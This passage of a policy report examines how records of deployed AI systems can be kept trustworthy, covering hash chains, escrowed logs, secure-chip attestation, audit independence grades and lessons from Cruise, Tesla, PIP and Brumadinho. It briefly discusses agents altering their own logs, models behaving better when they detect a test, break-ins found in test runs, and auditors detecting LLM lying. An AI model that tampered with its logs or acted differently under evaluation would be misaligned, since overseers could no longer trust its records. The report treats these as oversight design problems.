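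This arrangement creates a problem of trust on both sides. Other countries fear that the host will alter the data. The host fears that a foreign-designed box on its soil will send out secrets along with the earthquake readings. Encrypting everything would protect the data from the host but would also stop it from seeing what the box sends. Gustavus Simmons and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, worked on this problem during the Cold War, and digital signatures solve it:

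1. Equipment at the station holds a secret key that the operators can't read.
2. It uses the key to compute a short code from each block of data.
3. It sends the data in readable form, with the code attached.
4. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If somebody has changed a single digit, the check fails. The public key can't produce new codes, so those who check the data can't forge it.

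The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses it and gives all member states both the raw data and its analysis. A government that distrusts the centre can do its own analysis. The stations' coverage also overlaps. More than 20 of them picked up North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although it was small and North Korea hosts no station. Two weeks later, a station in Canada detected a trace of radioactive gas consistent with the test. A host country that suppressed its own station's data would still have to explain what other countries' stations had recorded.

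A signature proves only that nobody changed the data after the station signed it. It wouldn't have revealed the gauze in Xi'an, so the network also needs sensors in secure enclosures that show signs of intrusion. A signature also can't force a host to send data. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, four Russian stations that collect radioactive particles stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing such data was voluntary. Russia faced no substitute value for the missing days, as a power plant would have.

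### What AI monitoring lacks

Owner-run instruments have earned trust where the parties agreed on what to count, such as tons of sulphur dioxide, which are the same at every plant. C2ES (2009) argues that something can be verified only if measurement can characterise it. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user was harmful, so a company can lower its count of harmful replies by changing the definition, without altering the classifier. But C2ES adds that people can in principle measure almost anything, and points to a wildlife treaty whose secretariat grades countries' laws by judgement. A regulator could publish categories of harm with worked examples and test how often trained readers agree. Some useful quantities need no such agreement, including the number of conversations, the number of test runs with internet access and the days between an incident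 and its discovery.

Calibration is harder for AI classifiers than for pollution monitors. A cylinder of sulphur dioxide contains the same gas that the monitor measures in the smoke, but planted conversations like those in the threshold example may not resemble real ones. A company that kept copies of them could also train its classifier to catch them, so the regulator would need new ones for every test.

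AI companies' records are also hard to check against a second estimate. Sulphur emissions can be estimated from the amount of coal burned, and a satellite can detect haze over a city whose monitor is off, but most harmful conversations with AI leave no trace outside the company that anyone could link to them. Billing records and computing use could at least show whether the logs are complete, but not what the conversations contained.

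The rule on missing data would be easier to borrow. When Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found three break-ins, the runs it had left out were in effect counted as having none. A regulator could instead make a company assume that unsearched records contain incidents at the same rate as searched ones, or at a higher rate to discourage gaps. At Anthropic's rate, every 47,000 or so runs left out would have added one presumed break-in. The company would still have to report truthfully how many records it held, which billing and computing records would help verify.

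Accurate reporting was also inexpensive for power plant owners. In 2004, an allowance for an extra ton of sulphur dioxide cost about $300, while the penalty for each ton without one was nearly $3,000. An AI company that reports an extra incident can't buy an allowance for it, and the report may become evidence in a lawsuit. This gives the company a reason to look less carefully for incidents, and better instruments won't remove it.

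## Who holds the records of deployed AI systems, and how custody can be shared

Makers of automated vehicles also have reason not to look too hard for incidents, because a crash report can help somebody sue them. Since 2021 they have had to report certain crashes to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so vehicles have the longest official incident record of any deployed AI. Two of the biggest disputes over that record were mainly about who had a recording of a crash and who could access it.

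### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software didn't detect that she was underneath, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The taxi's cameras recorded all of this in a 45-second video. Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission. Within minutes of the crash, staff had a 14-second clip that showed the other car's role but not the dragging. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise briefed officials later that day. But senior executives were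 preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise for the whole accident, and the video they showed journalists stopped just before the taxi hit the woman.

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video to regulators without describing what it showed. In the call with NHTSA, the part with the dragging didn't play because of technical problems, and the staff didn't mention it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but its written report and a second report eight days later both left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* gives 3 November as the date of the first report that described it. By then California's motor vehicle department had suspended Cruise's permit, saying that it had learned of the dragging from another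 agency. Quinn Emanuel couldn't establish which video Cruise had shown that department.

Cruise paid three penalties:

- $112,500 to California's utilities commission, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withholding information, according to Claims Journal (2024)
- $1.5 million to NHTSA
- a $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation

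These add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian cost it $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included such an intent, though as part of a negotiated deal. The firm had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and documents, and its report included much that embarrassed Cruise. But Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that the firm also represented GM and that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. California's regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.

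NHTSA says it found the omission by watching the video it had requested from Cruise (SFist, 2024). Once the regulator had a copy, Cruise's written account was no longer the only evidence, although someone still had to compare the two.

### Tesla's missing crash data

In 2019 a Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, in Key Largo, Florida. The driver said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and had looked away to pick up a phone. The car saved a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, received confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. Tesla, which the victims would later sue, then held the only easily accessible copy.

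For years Tesla said it didn't have the data. A member of its Autopilot team testified that somebody had probably deleted the central copy, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. In 2024 the victims' lawyers got the car's computers back from the police and hired a hacker, who found the deleted data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

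Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. The lawyer also argued that the snapshot helped Tesla because it showed that the driver had time to react. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but made it pay the other side's costs of recovering it. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and liable for $243 million. Tesla was still appealing in November 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The hacker says Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that the same recovery would now be impossible.

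### Federal crash reporting for automated driving

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which run until April 2028. A company must report a crash within five days if an automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact and the crash:

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital
- involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
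- set off an airbag
- required a tow truck, if the car was built to drive itself and not just assist a driver

Companies that run self-driving vehicles must also report most minor crashes monthly. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The five days start when the company receives information about the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the information is unverified. A company therefore gains less by not looking for incidents than it would under California's AI law, where the deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. But the company reports the crash on a form and keeps the recordings unless NHTSA asks for them.

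Even with these rules, the public record has been late, incomplete and sometimes wrong. In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had reported crashes several months or more after they happened. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and says it has fixed the fault. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, and Tesla did so for its robotaxis. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the descriptions, released in 2026, suggested remote human operators were driving in at least two of the crashes. NHTSA says some companies also reported the wrong type of automation.

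Crash reports are also hard to compare across companies. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by late 2024. But according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, Smith told Reuters that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more crash data from them. A manufacturer whose cars send back less data would learn of fewer crashes and look safer.

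### What records exist for chatbots and agents

The evidence of what a chatbot did consists of digital records, rather than physical wreckage that the police could store. The company that runs it typically records its conversations or an agent's actions, along with the model version, the hidden instructions it was running under and any classifier scores. If one firm built the product using another's model, each may hold some of these records. Websites that an agent visits also have their own logs, as Hugging Face did.

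The company can usually delete or edit its own logs, and so can a cloud provider with enough access to the machines. An agent with write access to its log could alter it too. Much deletion is legitimate, since users ask for it and privacy law often requires it, but a court can order a company to stop. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it over copyright. Many users objected to this requirement, which ended in September.

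The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the businesses that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask for them. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties, along with the other high-risk rules, until December 2027 or later. The duties don't cover ordinary chatbots, which aren't high-risk. The Act lists what a log entry must contain only for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. It doesn't require companies to make later changes to the logs detectable or to store a copy with anyone else. Six months is also short. Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in of January 2026, so a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have lost the evidence by then.

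### Linking log entries with hashes

A company can keep its logs and still let outsiders detect later changes by using a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it.

A toy version starts with a fingerprint of 1. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. Suppose a company logs how many conversations it flagged on each of three days, and later changes the second day's count from 52 to 25.

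| Day | Original entry | Fingerprint | Altered entry | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 45 | 14 | 45 |
| 2 | 52 | 89 | 25 | 62 |
| 3 | 23 | 66 | 23 | 5 |

The altered chain is consistent with itself, so someone who saw only that version would notice nothing. But an outside witness who was given the last fingerprint, 66, on day 3 will know that something has changed when the company later produces a log ending in 5. This toy function is easy to defeat, because also changing the third entry to 84 brings the last fingerprint back to 66. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have so many possible fingerprints that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

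The witness never sees a conversation, so users lose little privacy. If the company chains fingerprints of the conversations rather than their text, it can delete a conversation and keep the fingerprint, and the chain still works. Related designs arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so that checking one entry among a million takes about 20 fingerprints instead of the whole log. If a company logged its classifier's settings this way, it couldn't later deny having moved the threshold. But the chain can only reveal later changes to an entry, not whether the entry was accurate when the company wrote it. If the company had originally entered 25 on the second day, everything would match.

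### Depositing copies with another body

A fingerprint can show that a record has changed or gone missing, but nobody can rebuild the record from it, so someone besides the company needs a copy. The company could encrypt its records each day and send them to a depository, which would check them against the witness's fingerprint and store them. The depository would release them only under conditions set in advance, such as a court order or a serious incident. If the company and a regulator each held half of the decryption key, the depository couldn't read the records by itself, but the company could block access by losing its half. It would be safer to split the key among three parties so that any two could use it.

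A deposited copy proves what the records contained on the day it arrived, and it remains if the company deletes its own. It would have spared the Florida plaintiffs years of searching. But storing every chatbot conversation twice would give thieves a second target, so it makes more sense to deposit only incident files, settings and a random sample of conversations.

### Running queries without releasing the data

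Researchers often need a number and not the records behind it. They can get one as follows:

1. The company loads the records into a secure environment, preferably run by a neutral host.
2. The host checks the records' fingerprint against the one the witness holds.
3. The researcher writes a program, tests it on made-up data and submits it.
4. The host runs the program and checks the results for private information.
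5. The researcher receives totals only.

The host can also add random noise to each total so that nobody can work out whether a particular conversation was included. With one common setting, the noise typically changes a count by one or two, which hardly affects a count of 1,000 but makes a count of three nearly useless. Repeated queries reveal more about individual conversations, so the host has to limit them.

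The researcher then knows the answer came from the records the company had committed to, as long as the host is honest. Unlike someone reading the company's published summaries, the researcher also chose the question.

### Proving which model produced an output

An auditor may test one model while the public uses another. Some chips can rule this out by running a model in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or change:

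1. The company publishes a fingerprint of the model and its settings.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of what it has actually loaded.
3. It signs a statement that contains this fingerprint and a new public key. The matching secret key never leaves the protected area.
4. Each output comes with a signature made with the secret key.
5. The auditor checks the signatures and compares the two fingerprints.

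The checks prove which model and settings produced the output, provided nobody has broken the chip's security. Researchers are developing mathematical proofs that don't depend on trusting a chip, but these take far more computing than running the model. Neither method would expose a model that behaves better when it detects a test. Volkswagen's cars cheated on emissions tests while running the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so the fingerprints would have matched.

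### Events that nobody logged

None of these methods shows that every event was logged. A hash chain can be intact, deposited and signed by a secure chip even if a whole set of an agent's runs is missing from it. Similarly, arms-control seals on declared material don't show that all material was declared.

Records can also be cut short by accident. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the example of a firm that monitored 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 of them because its readings may have been incomplete, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A truncated page still has a valid fingerprint, but that fingerprint covers only the first part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and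 what was left out and why. A false statement would still get through, but an auditor would have something specific to check.

Receipts could help detect some omissions from logs. If a chatbot gave each user a signed receipt for a conversation, a receipt with no matching entry would prove that the log was incomplete. The websites an agent visits could collect receipts in the same way. Receipts wouldn't help detect missing records of runs that involve no interaction with anyone outside the company.

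### What it costs to read a random sample

Even with a complete and honest log, an outsider has to find the harm in it. At 1 harmful conversation in 10,000, as in the threshold example, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about ten. The uncertainty depends almost entirely on that small number:

relative standard error = 1 ÷ √(harmful conversations found)

For ten cases this is 32%. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.8 to 18.4 cases, or from 1 in 21,000 conversations to 1 in 5,400. The auditor could say only that about 480 to 1,840 of the chatbot's 10 million monthly conversations were harmful.

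At a minute per conversation and $40 an hour, reading the sample would take about 1,670 hours and cost $67,000. Estimating the rate of harmful conversations to within 20% would require finding about 96 of them, which means reading 960,000 conversations for $640,000. The readers would also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they would report about 100 false cases along with the ten real ones, so somebody would have to reread everything they marked.

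The classifier's stored scores could reduce the number of conversations an auditor has to read. Suppose the classifier fails to flag 600 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, and 500 of those are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. A random sample of 10,000 from that group would contain about 50 harmful conversations, enough to estimate the 500 to within roughly a quarter. But the auditor would still know little about the other 9.9 million conversations. Even if a random sample of 10,000 of those contained no harmful conversations, the true number among them could be as high as 3,000. If the classifier fails to recognize one type of harm, it will give those conversations low scores, and sampling the highest-scoring conversations will miss them too.

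Using an AI system such as Clio to read the records costs much less than using people. However, if the auditor's model comes from the same family as the company's classifier, both may miss the same things.

### A protocol that grades independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, published in September 2026, accounts for that problem. It is designed for audits of AI agents and audits by AI agents. It scores an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, on how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system (the "substrate"), and on who could have altered the evidence.

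| Grade | Auditor | Substrate | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Ordinary logs held by the provider |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed, hash-linked logs with an outside witness |
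| 3 | Appointed and paid by someone else, with enforceable access | No shared AI components | Records made inside a secure chip, or with mathematical proof |

The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agents and tools involved, maps who pays and instructs whom, compares the two sides' technology, grades the evidence, and tests the system. A named person then signs the opinion, and the report gives the three scores. If a company won't disclose what its system runs on, the substrate score can't exceed 1.

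An audit's overall grade is its lowest score. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it uses the company's own model to read an agent's account of itself. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will score 2 on the first measure because the developer hires and pays it. If that auditor relies on ordinary logs, the audit can score at most 1 overall.

The substrate score has the most evidence from AI behind it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. The formula behind this is:

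independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 give about two votes. At 0.5, even a thousand judges would be worth less than two.

The headline result is weaker because it rests on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander say they chose rather than measured. In their model of an agent that checks invoices, an internal team with a second agent from the same family reports only 5.9% of the missed faults it could in principle have seen. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Under these assumptions, the second agent catches about 9.9% of the missed faults and the team reports 60% of those, which gives 5.9%.

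Using the lowest score as the overall grade is also debatable. It makes sense if someone can cheat by defeating only one safeguard, but a 2 for the auditor may not be as strong as a 2 for the evidence, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. The three separate scores are therefore more informative than the overall grade.

### How much access an audit needs

The protocol doesn't score how much the auditor can see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure what that is worth. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into a model, how many queries it got and how large it was. The auditors had three tasks:

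- **Fairness.** They estimated how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
- **Manipulation.** They judged whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or its answer to a different input. Here access to the model's internal layers was decisive.
- **Lying.** They tried to tell when four large language models were lying. Seeing one internal layer was crucial, while more data and computing helped modestly. With types of lie that the auditor hadn't trained on, deeper access sometimes didn't help, but more computing still did.

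A company that refuses access to its model could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries, but these would be a poor substitute for access if the auditor suspects manipulation. A signature from a secure chip might settle that suspicion more directly by proving which input the answer belonged to. Goyal and colleagues got their results in a controlled setting where they knew the right answers, and a better-designed auditor might need less. They mention logs as another resource to study but didn't test them, so a regulator can't use their results to determine how much model access an auditor could give up in exchange for logs.

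## Can accreditation make hired monitors credible?

Few people outside an AI company can tell whether its auditor asked for enough access or knew how to use it. Buyers of lifts and heart valves have the same problem with the firms that certify those products. The usual solution is accreditation: a body with authority from the state checks the certifier. The manufacturer still hires and pays the certifier, so the accreditor has to notice when that affects the result.

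### From the standard to the state

The system has four levels:

1. A standards body or regulator writes down what a product, system or organisation must do.
2. A certifier checks a client against those requirements and issues a certificate.
3. An accreditor checks that the certifier is competent and impartial.
4. The state appoints the accreditor and monitors it.

Britain's accreditor is UKAS, a non-profit organisation. Its *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021) sets out a four-year assessment cycle. Assessors read a certifier's documents, interview its staff and watch its auditors at work on clients' premises. They return every year, sometimes with little or no notice, and may make an extra visit to investigate a complaint. UKAS can suspend or withdraw accreditation.

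The assessors use a standard called ISO/IEC 17065 for firms that certify products. The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, an American accreditor, lists its requirements. A certifier may not make or sell the products it certifies, or advise its clients on designing them. Its staff must declare their ties to the companies they assess. It must have a way for outside interests to comment on its impartiality, and they may go to the authorities if its managers ignore them. Clients must promptly report changes that could affect their compliance. In the threshold example, a certification scheme that covered the classifier could require the company to report the new setting.

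The standard is much weaker on publication. A certifier must treat almost everything it learns about a client as confidential, unless the client agrees otherwise or the law requires disclosure. UKAS keeps its assessments confidential too, so the public has to trust UKAS to spot a lenient certifier.

UKAS generally gets its income from fees charged to the organisations it accredits, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation*. This gives it the same kind of conflict of interest as the certifiers it accredits. But UKAS is the only national accreditor the government recognises, so a British certifier can't easily switch to a more lenient one. The government must also monitor UKAS, and other experts must evaluate it regularly. A company can still use a certifier with no accreditation, unless a law or customer requires an accredited one. British certifiers have complained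 to the government that more unaccredited certifiers are appearing.

### What a certified AI management system shows

Accreditation already extends to AI through ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to develop or run AI responsibly. ISO (2025) then published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify those systems, including rules on conflicts of interest, auditors' skills, audit length and how often the certifier should return. Accreditors can use it to assess certifiers.

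An audit of a management system examines how a company makes decisions, and doesn't have to measure what its AI does to people. Suppose the company in the threshold example has a written procedure for changing its classifier, and an engineer followed it and got a manager's approval. The auditor could correctly conclude that the procedure was in order, even though the change halved reported harm without reducing actual harm. A better procedure might require staff to test the classifier with planted cases before and after each change, but somebody would still have to check the results.

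The certificate can also count towards the certification of an AI product, so that the same thing isn't tested twice. That saves money if the product certifier still measures the product. ISO/IEC 42006 has another gap, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. It covers who controls the auditor, but not whether the auditor and client rely on the same AI models or whether the client could have altered the evidence.

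### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Up to 400,000 women received silicone breast implants made by a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP's certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which is a private firm that a state designates to assess products under EU law. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It also certified the implants' design in 2004 and 2009, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The approved design used a gel made by Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

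TÜV Rheinland carried out 13 checks at PIP between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès pour le certificateur TÜV*. PIP's staff knew when the auditors were coming, hid the unapproved gel and removed purchases of it from the company's database. But they didn't invent purchases of the Nusil gel. The records showed that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. Auditors checked the purchasing department that November.

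TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials for many products and an auditor would have had to separate out the right orders and allow for gel already in stock. The firm said a certifier had no duty to do this without a warning sign. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland adds that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products, and that the criminal courts had found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. PIP certainly deceived the firm, but a year with no purchases at all should have led it to ask a question that the supplier could have answered.

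French health inspectors found the unapproved gel in March 2010, after doctors had reported an unusual number of ruptures. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) notes that nobody had tested the implants in a laboratory. Notified bodies already had the power to inspect manufacturers unannounced, but they had never used it.

Courts took years to decide how thoroughly TÜV Rheinland should have checked. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but did have to act on evidence that a product might not comply. The court left liability to national law. German courts had until then ruled in TÜV Rheinland's favour, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified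 Bodies*. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation held that the missing purchases were evidence that required action, and upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties. It sent the question of damages back to a lower court, which would have to reconsider the period for which the firm was responsible.

A French appeal court had already awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). That was almost 13 years after the fraud came to light, and a penalty that late gives a certifier little reason to risk annoying a client.

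The reforms concentrated on inspecting the notified bodies. Teams from several countries and the Commission carried out 25 joint assessments in 23 countries, according to the European Commission's *PIP action plan*, and the EU then made such assessments compulsory. EU Reporter found that a recheck of 689 certificates at one notified body led to 45 suspensions and 18 withdrawals, about 9% of the total. Under the medical device rules that took effect in 2021, manufacturers also face an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

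After the EU tightened its rules, there weren't enough notified bodies to recertify every device in time. The EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028 because it feared that hospitals would run short of critical devices, as the European Commission explained when it proposed changes in December 2025. Those changes would make routine audits less frequent and allow unannounced ones only "for-cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the notified bodies' own association warned that weaker surveillance could endanger patients. Its members earn fees from audits, but their concern is reasonable, because random visits don't require a cause and TÜV Rheinland maintained for years that it had seen none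 to look harder at PIP.

### Brumadinho and TÜV SÜD

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine owned by Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD, a German firm separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018. Brazilian law required the declarations, and Vale chose and paid TÜV SÜD to make them.

PIP had hidden the evidence from its auditors, but TÜV SÜD had calculated the worrying number itself. Engineers express the stability of a dam as a safety factor:

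safety factor = strength of the slope ÷ load on it

A slope with a factor of safety of 1 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD got 1.09 for the case in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid, but experts consulted by Vale had recommended at least 1.3. A TÜV SÜD engineer predicted in a May 2018 email that the dam would not pass and that Vale would ask whether the firm would sign anyway. Brazilian prosecutors say that another firm, Tractebel, had refused to sign and lost the work. They also say that TÜV SÜD was doing consulting work for Vale at the time. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

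In July 2019 a Brazilian judge held Vale responsible for the damage. Prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide in January 2020, but six years after the collapse no criminal court had reached a verdict. Hearings in a civil case against TÜV SÜD began in Munich in 2021. In 2023 Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle claims by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams.

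Brazil's mining regulator responded by setting a minimum safety factor of 1.3 for this kind of calculation, and a 2020 law banned dams of the same design. The minimum matters more for auditing, because an engineer who calculates 1.09 can no longer decide that it is good enough.

Testing TÜV SÜD's competence would not have helped much, since its engineers knew how to do the calculation. ISO/IEC 17065's ban on advising clients is more relevant, but the standard didn't apply because a stability declaration isn't a product certificate. The best chance of catching the problem would have been for an outsider to open the file, see the safety factor of 1.09 and ask why the firm had signed.

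### Public inspection of financial auditors

Inspectors from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees financial auditors, review the files of individual audits to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most others at least every three years. Unlike UKAS, it doesn't depend on fees from the firms it inspects, because it is funded mainly by a levy on listed companies and brokers.

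Some of the best evidence on the effect of inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, comes from auditors outside the United States. Many foreign companies list their shares in New York, but some of their home countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Clients still chose and paid their auditors, so the threat of inspection seems to have offset some of the pressure to be lenient.

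Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that a company's share price reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after the PCAOB began inspecting its auditor, as would be expected if investors trusted the figures more.

Inspection has not made audits reliably good, however. The PCAOB reported that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. The PCAOB picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Firms can also prepare for inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and reworked the files for those audits.

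The new rules also reduced the number of auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, counted more than 600 small firms that left the market. Those firms tended to do worse work than the ones that replaced them, so clients generally gained. AI has far fewer evaluators, so a similar loss could be harder to absorb.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

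The AI Act uses the same kind of notified body that certified PIP's implants, but for most high-risk systems it requires no outside assessor. Under "internal control", the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documents, then declares that the AI system complies.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
| --- | --- |
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
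| Biometric AI, such as face recognition, that fully follows approved EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric AI where those standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully followed them | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses that product under existing law |

A notified body must be independent of the provider and of the provider's competitors. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, has a less strict rule on competitors. The notified body examines the provider's quality system and documents, can test the AI system and must carry out periodic audits. For biometric systems, its certificate lasts up to four years. But the provider chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did with its own.

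The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules partly because of delays in writing the technical standards. Without those standards, a provider of a hiring program would be assessing its own product against general legal requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which another provider could interpret quite differently.

### Scoring evaluators of general-purpose models

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU instead has a voluntary code of practice. It expects developers to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched and can't find a qualified evaluator. The European think tank interface had argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators so that companies would feel safe sharing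 confidential information with them.

The AI Office has started on something close to accreditation. In July 2026 it presented draft requirements to experts from 19 organisations, and in October published its response to their comments. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts asked for clearer criteria on finance and management, and the Office says its views may still change.

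Scores suit this field better than a pass or fail, because evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research depend on developers in different ways. The public would benefit less from the scores if the Office kept them to itself, and so far it has spoken of communicating "parts of" the system. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the requirements also apply to evaluators that developers engage. A developer could therefore still choose the most lenient evaluator with an acceptable score.

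### Platform audits under Article 37

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of whether the largest online platforms meet their duties under the law, including the duty to assess and reduce risks from their recommendation algorithms. The auditor cannot have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, and must stop after ten consecutive years. The platform must publish the report but can remove confidential material.

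The Act requires these auditors to have expertise and professional ethics but not accreditation, and no equivalent of the PCAOB inspects their files. In the first round of reports, published in late 2024, most platforms had hired one of the four big accounting firms. Those firms have experience of checking whether a client followed a procedure, but it is much harder to judge whether a video app has properly assessed the risk to teenagers' mental health, and there is no accepted way to do it. NTIA cites the Mozilla Foundation's warning to the Commission in 2023, before the audits began, that few organisations were ready to do them and that many of the likely candidates had ties to the industry.

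The Commission also investigates platforms itself, so in principle it can check an auditor's findings against its own. But the Act gives it no register of approved auditors, so it can't remove a firm from one when the firm's reports are too generous.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City goes further than the AI Act on hiring software by requiring an outside audit. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

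The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

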